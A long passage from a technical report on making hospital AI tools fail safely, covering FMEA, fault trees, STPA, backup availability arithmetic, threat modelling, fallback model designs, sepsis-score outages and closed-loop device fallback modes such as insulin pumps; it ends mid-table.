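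So the apparent value of the check depends on where somebody set a cutoff, and Kornek and Bert concede that such cutoffs are arbitrary. The low weight on detection encourages engineers to prevent faults instead of catching them later, which is usually good advice. But a hospital can't retrain a commercial model, and detection may be the only one of the three scores it can change.

Incomplete hazard lists are probably a bigger problem than bad arithmetic. Shebl and colleagues asked two teams at English teaching hospitals to analyse the use of two antibiotics, then compared the results with three years of incident reports. Nine of the 22 relevant incidents were of kinds the teams had not listed, and seven of those nine were omitted doses. Kornek and Bert deliberately left omissions out of their radiotherapy template, assuming that staff carry out every step and that checklists deal with the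 rest. This would be a serious gap for clinical AI, because a scan that never reaches the model is an omission. A team can guard against it by asking, for each step, what would happen if it did not take place and nobody noticed.

### Working backwards from the harm

A fault tree begins with a harm and works back to its causes. Mercolli and colleagues drew one for the same workflow, with wrong treatment as the harm at the top. An "or" gate below it shows that the harm occurs if either the doctors prescribe the wrong treatment or staff deliver the right one wrongly. The branch that involves AI has an "and" gate, because the AI output must be wrong and the doctors must also overlook the error. The wrong output has another "or" gate below it, because either the input or the model may be at fault.

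Small probabilities roughly add at an "or" gate and multiply at an "and" gate, provided that the events are independent. Risk therefore falls at an "and" gate and can build up across a long row of "or" gates. For example, if the model were wrong on 2% of scans and doctors overlooked a tenth of those errors, about 0.2% of scans would lead to a wrong prescription by this route.

Mercolli and colleagues conclude that a hospital could in principle use even an unreliable model safely by putting all its effort into the doctors' review. This works in the diagram but is harder to achieve in a clinic. Doctors who must catch every error have to read each scan as carefully as if they had no AI, so the tool would save them little time. If they come to trust it, they will overlook more of its errors than the tree allows for. The gate should therefore use the share of errors that doctors overlook *after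 seeing the model's wrong answer*, which may be much higher than their usual error rate.

Teams generally use fault trees alongside FMEA. Hindmarsh and colleagues found 11 radiotherapy studies that used fault trees, and nine of them combined the two methods. The combination helps because a fault can cause several kinds of harm, each of which can have many other causes. *Development and clinical implementation of a digital system for risk assessments* describes a department that traced 57 failures to 11 final outcomes, such as a wrong dose or a wrong volume of tissue treated. Computer failures belong in the same tree. *Unified risk analysis in radiation therapy* recommends including the IT infrastructure and the network between devices, since treatment cannot go ahead without them.

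### Accidents in which nothing has broken

On a busy night, the head-CT triage tool's server could run slowly but still return every result within its ten-minute limit. The worklist would move flagged scans to the top, but a radiologist in the middle of a long case might not look at it until she had finished. An emergency doctor who has come to expect a call about any bleed within ten minutes would hear nothing and might send the patient back to the waiting room. Nobody would be acting on the patient's bleed, even though every component had met its specification. An FMEA could easily miss this hazard because there is no failed part to score.

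Analysts use system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to look for accidents of this kind. It treats safety as a control problem in which people and software give instructions, receive feedback and act on a model of what is happening. *Safety Assessment Review of a Dressing Assistance Robot* contrasts STPA with older techniques designed to anticipate broken components. Hospitals may need STPA because, according to *Systems‐theoretic process analysis of a CT‐guided online adaptive radiation therapy system*, an expert group of the American Association of Physicists in Medicine found that radiotherapy errors came more often from workflow than from equipment or software.

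Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp (2026), in *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems*, applied STPA to a doctor working with a diagnostic AI. They started with the losses they wanted to prevent, such as harm to the patient or delayed treatment, and the hazardous conditions that could lead to them, such as a doctor relying too heavily on the AI. They then drew a diagram showing who controls what and what feedback each controller receives. For every control action in the diagram, they identified when it would be unsafe and looked for possible causes.

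Four standard prompts guide the search for unsafe actions. For the action "flag this scan", an analyst would ask what happens if:

- the tool does not flag a scan that needs it;
- the tool flags a scan that doesn't need it, and pushes an urgent one down the list;
- the flag arrives too early, too late or in the wrong order;
- the flag disappears too soon or stays too long, for instance vanishing when one radiologist opens the scan just before handing over to the next shift.

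Hagiwara and colleagues found 12 unsafe control actions and 22 scenarios that could cause them. In one scenario, the AI's explanation is technically correct but does not match how the doctor thinks about the case, and the doctor misreads it. The researchers deliberately left out bad data, faulty algorithms and the scanner, so their analysis covers only part of what a hospital needs. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) applied STPA more broadly, from the collection of training data to clinical use, but the project it analysed was not yet fully in clinical use and the analysts had to work from simulated use.

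STPA's main practical weakness is the length of its output. Hindmarsh and colleagues list a study that applied both FMEA and STPA to the same radiosurgery process. FMEA produced 132 failure modes, eight of them above the team's threshold for high risk. STPA produced 83 unsafe control actions and 472 scenarios, all unranked. Its value for AI is also uncertain. Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, observe that researchers had adapted STPA to many machine-learning systems, but no one had established how well the adaptations worked. A hospital with limited time would probably do best to use STPA only for the handovers between software and people, and FMEA for the rest.

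### How long the tool will be down

A fault tree with numbers can also predict availability. Suppose, for illustration, that the head-CT tool depends on seven things: the hospital network, the image archive, the routing software, the login service, the internet connection, the model server and the software that returns the results. Each works 99.9% of the time, so each is down for just under nine hours a year. The tool needs all seven at once, so its availability is 0.999 to the power of seven, or 99.3%, which is about 61 hours of downtime a year.

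Even a fairly mediocre backup, one that works 99% of the time and fails independently of the main system, would cut the hospital's time without a working system by a factor of 100. Both would be down together for only 1% of the main system's 61 hours of downtime, or about 37 minutes.

This result holds only if the two systems fail independently, and common-cause failures break that assumption. If 10% of the main system's outages also take out the backup, the hospital loses both for 10% of 61 hours, or 6.1 hours, plus about half an hour when unrelated outages happen to overlap.

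| Arrangement | Time per year with neither system working |
|---|---|
| No backup | 61 hours |
| Independent backup, 99% available | 37 minutes |
| The same backup, but 10% of outages disable it too | 6.7 hours |
| 10% shared outages, backup improved to 99.99% | 6.1 hours |
| 5% shared outages, backup still 99% available | 3.6 hours |

The bottom two rows show that money is better spent on reducing shared failures than on a more reliable backup. Halving the share of outages that affect both systems cuts downtime by three hours a year, while making the backup a hundred times more reliable cuts it by about half an hour.

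A hospital can estimate that share by checking which dependencies the backup has in common with the main system. The simple sorting rule built into the worklist does not need the internet, the model server or the routing software, but it probably needs the hospital network and the login service. If the two systems share those two of the seven dependencies, the hospital would have neither system for about 18 hours a year. Ten per cent may therefore be optimistic, even for a backup that sounds separate.

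Buying a second AI product does not necessarily help either. Suppose a hospital has two head-CT products from different companies, each down for 1% of the year. If they fail independently, both will be down together for about 53 minutes a year. But if both companies rent servers from the same cloud provider, and a tenth of each product's downtime comes from failures at that provider, they will be down together for about nine and a half hours. The hospital may not know that they share a provider unless it asks. Two products can also share a login service or, as the CrowdStrike outage showed, the same security software.

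Backup copies of data have the same weakness. *Enhancing cyberattack resiliency through the radiotherapy backup and recovery dashboard tool* warns that ransomware can infect the backups of entire applications, and that a hospital's security policy may then quarantine them. Staff would lose the backup when they needed it, even if it had worked in every test.

The starting figures in these calculations may be much too optimistic for a new AI tool. Huang and colleagues' rib-fracture detector, for example, was down for 14 of 93 days, which is an availability of about 85%. The calculations also treat a system as available whenever it responds, so a model that returned wrong answers all year would have an availability of 100%.

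### When somebody chooses the failure

The 37-minute figure assumes that the primary system and its backup fail together only by chance, but an attacker can make them fail together. A backup that works 99% of the time is unavailable for about 88 hours a year. An attacker who has read the maintenance calendar can strike during those hours, or can disable the backup first. The chance of losing both systems is then much higher than 1% of the chance of losing the primary.

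In the availability calculation, the seven dependencies contribute equally to downtime, and improving any of them helps a little. An attacker, however, needs to compromise only the weakest one. If an administrator has reused a password for the login service, more reliable servers will not stop someone who obtains it from logging in.

FMEA scores have the same problem. Mercolli and colleagues gave the non-robust model an occurrence score of 3 on the explicit assumption that nobody would attack it. They had no way to score an attack, because the frequency of attacks depends on what criminals want and how easy the hospital is to attack. FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), a guidance document for manufacturers, similarly states that past data and modelling cannot give the likelihood of a cybersecurity incident, in a passage quoted by Censinet, which sells risk-management software.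 Instead of likelihood, Censinet advises scoring how easily an attacker could exploit a weakness and how badly patients would suffer.

The structure of a fault tree is still useful when its events can't be given probabilities. A cut set is any set of events that together guarantee the harm, so each cut set is a possible plan for an attacker. The hospital can assess how difficult each plan would be to carry out. An "and" gate still offers protection if the attacker has to break into two separate systems, but almost none if one stolen password opens both.

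Threat modelling makes these questions systematic by describing an attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. For the head-CT tool, one plausible attacker is a ransomware gang that wants money, knows nothing about the model and has a stolen administrator password. Its attack will be obvious, so the main question is whether that password also gives access to the fallback. A different attacker might want one patient's bleed to go unnoticed. This person needs to alter a single image or remove a single flag, and will try to leave everything else working. Only a check on the answers themselves could catch this silent failure.

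A threat model for the AI model itself can be mathematically exact. It defines the attacker's capabilities as a set of permitted changes to the input, such as altering each pixel by no more than a tiny amount. The AI model is robust on a given image if its answer stays correct under every change in the set. An earlier version of *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (Mercolli et al., 2022) explains that a claim of robustness needs such a limit because an attacker who may change anything can always succeed. It adds that makers of medical software seldom reveal how their models work, which makes some attacks harder. Secrecy is still a weak defence, because an adversarial example built for one model often fools others.

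The methods for accidents can be adapted to include attackers. *SAMD* (2026) applies a security version of STPA to medical devices that use AI. This version also looks for unsafe control actions, but asks how somebody could cause them deliberately. In the example of the late flag on the busy night, the analyst would ask who could delay a flag and whether anyone would notice. Hindmarsh and colleagues also found one radiotherapy team that had used FMEA for ransomware. The team listed 33 failures and looked for those whose scores rose because of an attack. It sensibly avoided needing the probability of an attack by assuming that one had happened and asking which parts of the clinic became more dangerous.

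A hospital can draw up a threat model for its own network, passwords and backups, but not for a commercial model it cannot inspect. The FDA expects manufacturers to do threat modelling, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), but hospitals do not generally see the results. Mercolli and colleagues want suppliers to give customers the threat model they used and the tests they ran against it. They argue that a hospital without those documents should assume the worst about the software and put its safeguards elsewhere in the process.

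## Software designs that fall back to simpler methods

A hospital that has written down a sequence of fallbacks still needs software to switch between them. One detailed design comes from online payments, where a model has a fraction of a second to answer. *Hierarchical Fallback Architecture for High Risk Online Machine Learning Inference* (Polleti, Del Sant and colleagues, 2025) describes how the payment company Trustly keeps checking transactions for fraud when parts of its system fail. Trustly's main model uses data from the customer's own bank, which may be offline.

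### Four failures and three fallbacks

The design covers four kinds of failure. A bank's incoming data may be missing or corrupted. The computers that run the model may fail, leaving it unavailable, or they may answer most requests normally but a few far too slowly, as can happen when traffic surges on a football weekend.

While everything works, one main model scores every payment. Three fallbacks stand behind it, in this order:

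1. If a group of inputs is missing, the software sends the request to a version of the model that Trustly trained without that group.
2. If the main model does not answer in time, the software either tries again or uses another available model. The choice depends on the payment, the chance of a second failure and the time left.
3. If no model server responds, a small model inside the payment application scores the transaction. It uses fewer inputs and little memory, and it runs whenever the application does.

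There is little time for the second step. Polleti and colleagues give the example of a 300-millisecond limit for the whole answer. If the software waits 100 milliseconds for each attempt, it can try three times, but then has no time left for a fallback. Calling the fallback models at the same time as the main one would solve this but waste a lot of computing power, so they suggest doing it only for large payments.

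With N groups of inputs, there are 2^N − 2 possible backup models, one for each combination that leaves out at least one group but not all of them. That is 14 models for four groups and 1,022 for ten. Polleti and colleagues give the number as N factorial, which is right for three groups but not for more. They advise keeping only a few models in practice. If a model that uses one group does as well as a model that uses two, the two-group model is unnecessary.

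The published results are limited. Polleti and colleagues measured how well each model separated fraud from honest payments, using the area under the precision-recall curve, which suits rare events. The weakest ordinary backup scored about 9% worse than the main model, and the last-resort model built into the application scored about 58% worse. They did not test the system by deliberately breaking parts of it, and they do not report how much fraud got through during real failures. They accept the weak last-resort model because less than 0.00001% of Trustly's volume reaches it, which is about three seconds of payments a year if volume is spread evenly.

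### What a hospital would have to change

One day without a network is 0.27% of a year, about 27,000 times Trustly's figure. A hospital's last-resort model would therefore score patients for hours at a time. If it were 58% worse than the usual model, showing no score would probably be safer.

Trustly can also tell which requests need extra protection, because it knows the size of a payment before scoring it. The natural equivalent in medicine is urgency, but a hospital uses the triage tool to determine that. It would have to rely on a cruder indicator available in advance, such as whether the scan came from the emergency department.

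Clinicians usually act on a clinical score, so they need to know which model produced it. Each backup also needs its own alert threshold and separate testing on the hospital's patients. But most clinical tools can take minutes to respond, which leaves more time for retries.

The largest gap in the design is detecting corrupted data. Trustly's software can choose the right backup once somebody has flagged a group of inputs as unhealthy, but Polleti and colleagues don't explain how to detect inputs that keep arriving with wrong values. Suppose a laboratory starts to report creatinine, a measure of kidney function, in different units. Every value would be about 88 times too high or too low, but a timeout wouldn't catch the error because the data would still arrive on time. A hospital would need to check that each input is within a plausible range and compare today's average with last month's.

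Attackers can also exploit a fallback by overloading the main model so that the weaker one handles their input. A hospital should treat an unexplained run of fallbacks as a possible attack and tell its security staff as well as the supplier.

### Is a backup model more predictable?

Polleti and colleagues prefer separate backup models to a single main model built to tolerate missing data. They argue that a backup trained without the bank's data performs equally well whether or not the bank is online, whereas nobody can predict how much a robust main model's performance will drop when the bank is offline. They did not compare the two approaches.

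The closest test partly supports these designs. In *Do More Modalities Always Help?*, Sui, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained models on text and images together, then removed every image at test time. Models of the same design trained only on text did better in all 27 combinations of model design and dataset. In the nine combinations that involved chest X-rays, losing the image lowered the combined models' F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and balances missed cases against false alarms, by an average of 3.1 points. A text-only backup would have avoided about half of that loss. Training on both kinds of data seems to make a model's handling of text depend on the image.

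However, the combined models had not been trained on examples with missing images, so they were not the kind of robust model Polleti and colleagues had in mind. Sui and colleagues also trained three models on a non-medical set of pictures and sentences to work with or without the image. Without the image, these models came within 0.2 to 2.5 points of the text-only backups, but the training lowered their scores by 0.5 to 1.4 points when the image was present. Most of the backup's advantage therefore disappears when developers train the main model to handle missing images.

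Another experiment found the opposite. Jin, Mazhude and colleagues (2026), in *A Personalized Computational Framework for Assessing the Sufficiency of Partially Observed Data*, predicted which heart-surgery patients would need a ventilator for more than 24 hours, and which outpatients would die within ten years. In most cases, one full model with many plausible values filled in for the missing inputs beat a set of separate models, each trained on one subset of inputs. The separate models were also less predictable, because their accuracy fluctuated when they had only a few inputs.

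Backup models can also run short of training data. *Compatibility of Missing Data Handling Methods across the Stages of Producing Clinical* prediction models (2025)

 notes that some combinations of available inputs may occur in too few patients to train a model on. In *Prediction Modeling from an EHR-Derived Allostatic Load Index with Informatively Missing Biomarkers* (2026), the records fell into 16 such patterns, the rarest with one patient and the commonest with 243. A hospital preparing for an outage can avoid this problem. It can take all its past patients, delete the inputs that the outage would remove, and train the backup on what is left.

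The same technique weakens the argument about predictability. A hospital can delete the laboratory results from old records, run either type of model on them, and measure in advance how much each model's performance drops. The backup still has one advantage when data are corrupted. A hospital cannot test every way a feed might fail, but a model that never reads the feed gives the same answer however garbled the feed is, provided that somebody notices the problem and switches to the backup.

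### How much accuracy clinical models lose

In *MuteBench*, Zheng, Kan and colleagues (2026) tested six models on nine sets of heart, brain, intensive care and wearable-sensor data with some inputs removed. They measured AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient with a condition above a random patient without it. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. For four of the datasets, the table shows results for the model that did best with complete data.

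| Data | Complete | 20% of inputs removed | 50% of inputs removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care records (MIMIC-IV) | 0.811 | 0.777 | 0.736 |
| 12-lead ECG (PTB-XL) | 0.883 | 0.873 | 0.848 |
| Sleep recordings (Sleep-EDF) | 0.984 | 0.980 | 0.960 |
| Heart sounds (CirCor) | 0.796 | 0.783 | 0.755 |

ECG leads record much of the same information, so the others can make up for a lost one. The intensive care records combine measurements, images, ECGs and notes, which are harder to replace.

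These drops probably understate the effect of a sudden outage, because Zheng and colleagues removed inputs during training as well as testing. In a separate experiment, they moved models to a second dataset and removed ECG leads only during testing. With half the leads gone, one model's score fell from 0.729 to 0.658, while two others lost 0.033 and 0.013. They also removed inputs at random, which averages the loss of vital inputs with the loss of trivial ones. A real outage removes every input from one source at once, which they list as untested.

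A generative model that reconstructed missing ECG signal raised AUROC by up to 0.038 when part of a lead was missing, but lowered it by 0.006 to 0.028 when the whole lead was missing. The model worked on one lead at a time, so it had no signal to use when a lead was absent. A method that used the other leads might do better.

Specialised designs for missing data offer fairly small gains. *Reliability-Aware Probabilistic Fusion for Multimodal Learning with Incomplete Evidence* (2026) reports an average AUROC of 0.798 across the 14 incomplete combinations of data types in one clinical dataset, against 0.783 for a competing design. With only one type of data available, the figures were 0.743 and 0.717. On a second dataset, the new design and its closest competitor both scored 0.701. *Fusion or Confusion?* (2025) likewise found that elaborate methods did not reliably beat a simple baseline on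 hospital data. A hospital would learn more by testing its own model with each feed removed than by looking for a more sophisticated architecture.

Sometimes a hospital can reduce its need for a fallback by using a model that requires fewer data feeds. In *Design Choices for Multimodal Transformer Learning with Missing and Longitudinal Healthcare Data* (2026), adding scans and gene activity to clinical records gave only limited and inconsistent improvements for lung and kidney cancer. If a simpler model is nearly as good, a hospital could use it every day and have one less connection that might fail.

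### The parts, and the harm each can do

A **time limit** stops the software from waiting forever for an answer. If the limit is too short, it will mostly discard answers for the cases that take longest to analyse. A whole-body trauma CT has far more slices than a routine head scan and takes longer to analyse, so a short limit could remove the AI result for some of the most badly injured patients.

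**Retries** help with brief, unrelated glitches. If 5% of requests fail independently and the software tries three times, all three attempts fail only 0.0125% of the time. During an outage, failures are not independent, and retrying only delays the fallback. It can also prolong the outage, because if every workstation sends a request and then three retries, an overloaded server receives four times its normal traffic. If the first request succeeded but its confirmation was lost, a retry repeats an action that was already carried out. This is harmless when the request is to display a scan, but a repeated drug order could give the patient two doses. The software should attach a unique number to each order so that the receiving system can ignore duplicates.

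A **circuit breaker** stops the retries. After, say, five failures in a row, it stops calling the service for a minute and sends every request to the fallback. It then lets one trial request through and restores normal service if that succeeds. However, if a single faulty scanner produces files that crash the model, the breaker may cut off AI results for patients scanned on every other machine. A separate breaker for each scanner would limit the damage.

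**Health checks** are small, regular requests that test whether a service is working. The simplest type only confirms that the server responds, so a status light can stay green while the model returns nonsense. Staff may then trust the output more than they would have without the light. Sending a test scan with a known bleed through the system is slower but much more informative, because it checks whether the model still detects the bleed.

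Software can also **reuse the last result** until it expires. *Improving sepsis prediction in intensive care with SepsisAI* describes a system that reuses vital signs for up to 4 hours and laboratory values for up to 24, which cut the share of missing inputs from 79% to 22%. The developers chose these limits because staff had repeated the measurements within that time for at least 75% of patients. This is a sensible guide to how often tests happen, but it doesn't show how long a result stays accurate. If a patient is deteriorating, presenting a normal result from 20 hours ago as current is dangerous. Yang and colleagues propose giving every input a measurement time and an age limit, and having stale or contradictory records trigger a query instead of silently affecting the output.

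A **local model** on a hospital computer can keep working when the internet connection fails. It is usually smaller and less accurate than the main model, as Trustly's is. It may also lack the main model's latest updates or alert threshold without anyone noticing, because it rarely runs. Running both models on the same cases every week and comparing their answers would reveal this.

Tools built on large language models can **switch to another provider** when the first is down. The switch looks seamless because both models accept the same instructions and write fluent text, but the substitute may never have been validated for the task. Yang and colleagues cite a study in which two models, both since superseded, assigned cancer stages from 80 scan reports. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 93.8% of the time and ChatGPT 4o 91.3%, but errors clustered around ambiguous findings, for which the models applied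 different thresholds. An outage could therefore change the stage assigned to a patient with an ambiguous finding. The hospital also needs an agreement with the second provider about patient data before it sends any.

### A simple controller behind a complex one

Runtime assurance deals with a system that responds but may be steering the patient towards harm, unlike the components above, which react when a service fails to respond. Its best-known form is the Simplex design, which has a complex controller, a simple controller that engineers have verified thoroughly, and a monitor that switches control between them.

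The monitor must switch while the simple controller can still rescue the situation. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI adjusts an infusion of a drug that raises blood pressure, and that the patient's average pressure must stay above 65. Behind the AI is a fixed dosing rule. If pressure can fall by at most 2 points a minute, the fixed rule takes 3 minutes to stop a fall, and the monitor checks every minute, then it has to switch at

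65 + 2 × (3 + 1) = 73.

If the monitor checked only every five minutes, the switching point would rise to 81. Doctors who wanted to keep the pressure near 75 would then always get the fixed rule and never the AI. A fast monitor and a quick-acting fallback let the AI stay in control over a wider range of pressures.

This design is attractive because the monitor responds in the same way to a software bug, an unusual patient or a deliberate attack, so nobody has to work out why the AI went wrong. But it relies on the assumption that pressure cannot fall faster than 2 points a minute, which may be false for a patient who is bleeding. It also relies on an accurate sensor. If the sensor reads 20 points too high, the monitor and both controllers all use the wrong pressure, which is another common-cause failure.

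Simplex suits devices that measure and adjust something continuously, and some medical devices have comparable fallback modes. It is much less useful for diagnosis, because a missed bleed on a scan does not push any measurement outside a safe range, which is what a monitor would detect. The nearest equivalent for an advisory tool is a limit on its output, such as a maximum drug dose it can recommend.

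### A sepsis score without its laboratory feed

Sepsis is life-threatening organ damage caused by the body's response to an infection. Many hospitals run software that estimates each patient's risk every 15 minutes from vital signs, laboratory results and other records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the second version of Epic's sepsis software at four US health systems and found AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.92 (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*).

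Without the laboratory feed, such a score would lose some of its most useful inputs. In *Early Sepsis Prediction Using Publicly Available Data*, the three most useful items in the patient's record were temperature and two laboratory results, white cell count and lactate (which builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen). A model like the one in *Development of a machine learning–based sepsis prediction model for real-world clinical settings*, which relies mainly on routine blood tests, would have little data left to use.

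In a hypothetical case, the link from the laboratory to the patient record fails at 10 p.m. A patient on a surgical ward had a normal lactate of 1.5 at 8 p.m. By midnight she is alert, with a temperature of 38.3°C, a pulse of 104, a systolic blood pressure of 108, an oxygen saturation of 95% without extra oxygen, and 22 breaths a minute. The laboratory has just measured her lactate at 4.2, which is dangerously high, but the result does not reach the ward's screens.

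If nobody has set a rule for missing inputs, the software may keep producing scores without them. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes a locally trained model that accepts missing values without filling them in, except for oxygen delivery, where the software assumed that a patient with no entry was breathing room air. That assumption is usually reasonable, but if the oxygen feed failed, it would make patients on high-flow oxygen look healthier than they were.

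A model that accepts missing values can misjudge a patient's risk during an outage. Catoire, Genuer and Proust-Lima (2026) explain in *Prediction with Missing Data* that the absence of a value can itself carry information, as when a head-injury patient's medication list is blank because he is too badly hurt to answer questions. In sepsis, a missing value may well indicate lower risk instead. Normally, a patient has no recent lactate result because no doctor was worried enough to order the test, so a model can learn to treat a missing result as a good sign. During an outage, the result is missing for reasons unrelated to the patient's condition, but the model will still lower her risk score.

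**Filling in the missing values** is the least visible response. If the software carries forward the lactate of 1.5 under a 24-hour limit, it will treat her as normal until 8 p.m. the next day. An average from other patients would be just as misleading. Jin and colleagues offer a safer method that fills the gaps 100 times with different plausible values. If all 100 resulting scores fall on the same side of the alert threshold, the missing results probably would not change the decision, and staff can use the score. Otherwise, the patient needs the test.

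In Jin and colleagues' two groups, 86% and 91% of patients needed no more than half of the inputs to reach a settled decision. Reaching one would be harder during a laboratory outage, because the study supplied the most important inputs first and an outage may remove exactly those. A settled decision can still be wrong, since it only matches what the full model would have decided. The patients who remained unsettled were near the threshold, where the ten-year mortality model did no better than chance (AUROC 0.46) even with complete data.

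A model that uses only vital signs doesn't need estimates of missing laboratory values, but it needs its own alert threshold. Even with a single product, Wong and colleagues had to set the threshold anywhere from 14 to 37 on a 100-point scale to catch 60% of sepsis cases at different sites. A hospital that switched models but kept the old threshold could double its alerts or lose most of them. The hospital can measure the fallback model's accuracy on its own records beforehand, and should not switch to that model during an outage if it hasn't.

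An established bedside score needs no model. British hospitals use NEWS2, the National Early Warning Score, which gives points for abnormal vital signs, reduced alertness and extra oxygen. The patient scores 2 for her breathing rate and 1 each for oxygen saturation, blood pressure, pulse and temperature, a total of 6. A score of 5 or more calls for an urgent review. NEWS2 detects general deterioration rather than sepsis specifically, so some reviews will find a different problem. Nurses can calculate it on paper, so it would still work if the electronic record were also lost. Some other bedside rules do depend on the failed feed, such as the older SIRS criteria for sepsis, which include the white cell count.

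**Showing no score** avoids presenting an unreliable one, and it has a precedent. Epic advises against using its model's scores in the first hour if a patient has no blood count yet, because early scores were too variable. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded 9.8% to 30.1% of sepsis cases, depending on the site, because those patients met the sepsis criteria before a usable score existed. The rule is reasonable, but it leaves many sick patients to the judgement of staff, who need to know that they have no usable score for these patients.

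The display matters as much as the method. These messages are illustrations, with invented scores:

| Response | What the screen should show | Likely mistake if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Fill in the values | "Estimated risk 22 to 41, alert level 35. No laboratory results since 22:00. Send blood test." | Staff see a single score of 28 and move on |
| Vital-signs model | "Backup score 31, alert level 24. Not comparable with earlier scores." | Staff compare 31 with the previous 33 and think she is improving |
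| NEWS2 | "Sepsis score off. NEWS2 is 6: urgent review." | Staff wait for a sepsis alert before acting |
| No score | "No sepsis score since 22:00: laboratory link down. Phone the laboratory for results." | Staff read an empty box, or a zero, as low risk |

Any panel that explains the score must also account for missing data. According to *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026), researchers have generally judged models that handle missing data by their accuracy, without checking whether the models attribute their predictions to data that is present. If lactate was never measured, a panel that listed "normal lactate" as a reason for a low score would be worse than no explanation.

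NEWS2, with a clear notice that the sepsis score is off, looks like the best default for this ward. Staff already know how to act on it, and it needs none of the missing data. The repeated filling-in method could be a useful addition once the hospital has tested it with all laboratory values removed together. For this patient, though, the quickest remedy is a telephone call, because the analysers are still working and laboratories commonly phone through dangerous results. A lactate of 4.2 would settle the question within a minute.

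When the link comes back, several hours of results will arrive together and the software will rescore every patient in the hospital at once. Dozens of alerts could sound within a few minutes, some about patients doctors have already treated. The software should put the highest-risk patients first and keep the warning beside each name until that patient has a fresh result.

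## Medical devices and AI services that already run with a fallback

If a sepsis score loses its laboratory data, it can disappear from the screen while nurses go back to their usual observations. But a closed-loop device, which adjusts a patient's treatment based on sensor readings, has to set a dose even when its sensor fails, though that dose may be zero. Engineers therefore plan a fallback for these devices from the start, and some of the devices record how often the fallback takes over.

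### Stopping a closed-loop device safely

A closed-loop device has a sensor that measures something about the patient, an algorithm that calculates an adjustment, and a pump, valve or similar part that makes it. Examples include ventilators that adjust oxygen delivery based on the patient's blood oxygen level and pumps that adjust a drug's dose based on blood pressure. FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) gives manufacturers non-binding advice on designing these devices. Much of the advice refers them to IEC 60601-1-10, an international standard for this type of controller. The standard defines a fallback mode as the state a device enters when it stops operating because it has detected a fault.

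The device first has to detect the fault. A loose sensor is easy to detect, but detecting one whose readings drift slowly from the true value may require a second sensor for comparison. The FDA also wants devices to warn users when treatment isn't working even though no part has failed, for instance when a pump has run at its maximum rate for longer than expected without reaching its target. This check can catch problems whose causes nobody listed in advance.

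In the FDA's main example, a sensor disconnects while a device is giving a drug. The device alerts the user and continues at a predetermined rate. The patient still gets treatment until somebody comes, but a fixed rate may be safe only for a limited time. The FDA therefore asks manufacturers to consider how quickly users can react, what training they need and whether they can reach the controls. If a nurse usually needs five minutes to reach the bed, a rate that could harm the patient within three minutes is not a safe fallback.

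The nurse may also have lost track of how the patient is doing, which the FDA calls loss of situational awareness. For example, a closed-loop pump might keep the blood pressure of a patient with internal bleeding normal by tripling the dose of a drug, so the pressure alarm stays silent. Without the pump, the falling pressure and the need to keep raising the dose would have alerted the nurse. When the sensor fails, he takes over a patient who looks stable on the monitor but is getting much worse.

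To make this handover safer, the FDA recommends that the screen show why the mode changed, how much drug the device has given, how the patient's vital signs have changed and how to fix the fault. The information a device passes on when automatic treatment ends is its exit criteria. The FDA also wants devices to display the dose during normal operation, since a rising dose may be the only visible sign that a patient is deteriorating.

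Entrance criteria are the information a device needs before it starts or restarts automatic treatment. For example, the device has to prompt staff to enter any extra dose a nurse gave by hand during the fault. Otherwise, the algorithm could add more drug before that dose has taken full effect. A triage tool that restarts after an outage has a milder version of this problem, because it needs a record of which scans radiologists have already read.

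Fixed limits give some protection against faults that the device does not detect. A manufacturer can cap the dose, the total given over time and how fast the dose changes. One of the FDA's examples is an anaesthetic machine that never supplies gas with less than 21% oxygen, the proportion in air.

The guidance gives no specific recommendations on machine learning. It asks manufacturers who use it to describe the model and its training, to show that the patients in their data resemble the intended ones, and to discuss the design and test plan with the agency. The advice on fallback modes applies to learned controllers too. However, a learned model can make poor decisions about a patient unlike those in its training data even when every sensor and pump works, and the guidance does not explain how a device should detect this. The warning about a pump stuck at its maximum rate would catch only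 some of these cases.

A well-designed fallback can still fail if users don't respond to it. When safety depends on a user stepping in, the FDA wants test evidence that users do. It also recommends that clinical studies record what users do when a device enters a fallback mode.

### An insulin pump that loses its sensor

Automated insulin delivery is the closed-loop treatment that patients most often manage themselves at home. A sensor under the skin measures glucose, and an algorithm adjusts the background (basal) insulin that a pump delivers. With many systems, the user still has to enter meals. Most of these algorithms use conventional control equations rather than machine learning, but a missing sensor causes the same problem as a missing data feed.

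Stopping insulin would be dangerous within hours for someone with type 1 diabetes, because their body makes little or none. Continuing at the last automatic rate could also be dangerous if the pump was giving a lot of insulin to bring down a high reading. The MiniMed 670G, an older system, has an intermediate step called Safe Basal, in which the pump gives background insulin at a fixed rate. *Fast Acting Insulin Aspart Compared with Insulin Aspart*, a trial in 670G users, gives the limit for this step as 1.5 hours. If the problem continues, the pump switches to manual mode and delivers insulin at rates the user programmed in advance.

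For example, if a sensor expires at 2 a.m., Safe Basal could last until 3.30. The user then has to check her glucose with a finger-prick, correct it if necessary, fit a new sensor and wait for it to warm up. If she sleeps through the alarm, she still receives background insulin, but the pump cannot reduce it if her glucose falls. Her programmed rates may also be out of date if she has spent months in automatic mode and had no reason to review them.

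*A Review of Safety and Design Requirements of the Artificial Pancreas* recommends that users always know whether automatic control is working and be able to stop it safely for at least 15 minutes, for instance to change a sensor. Safe Basal allows interruptions considerably longer than 15 minutes.

Safe Basal and manual mode can run without the sensor, but they still need insulin to get through the tube. A blockage is a common-cause failure because it disables automatic mode and both fallbacks, so only an injection will help. *One-year experience of hybrid closed-loop system in children and adolescents* reports six episodes of high glucose serious enough for families to phone the diabetes team, four of them due to blocked infusions. No child had severe low glucose or needed to go to hospital.

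### How often pumps leave automatic mode

The 670G trial compared two types of insulin and recorded 1,194 exits from automatic mode. The table combines the two groups.

| Why the pump left automatic mode | Exits | Share |
|---|---|---|
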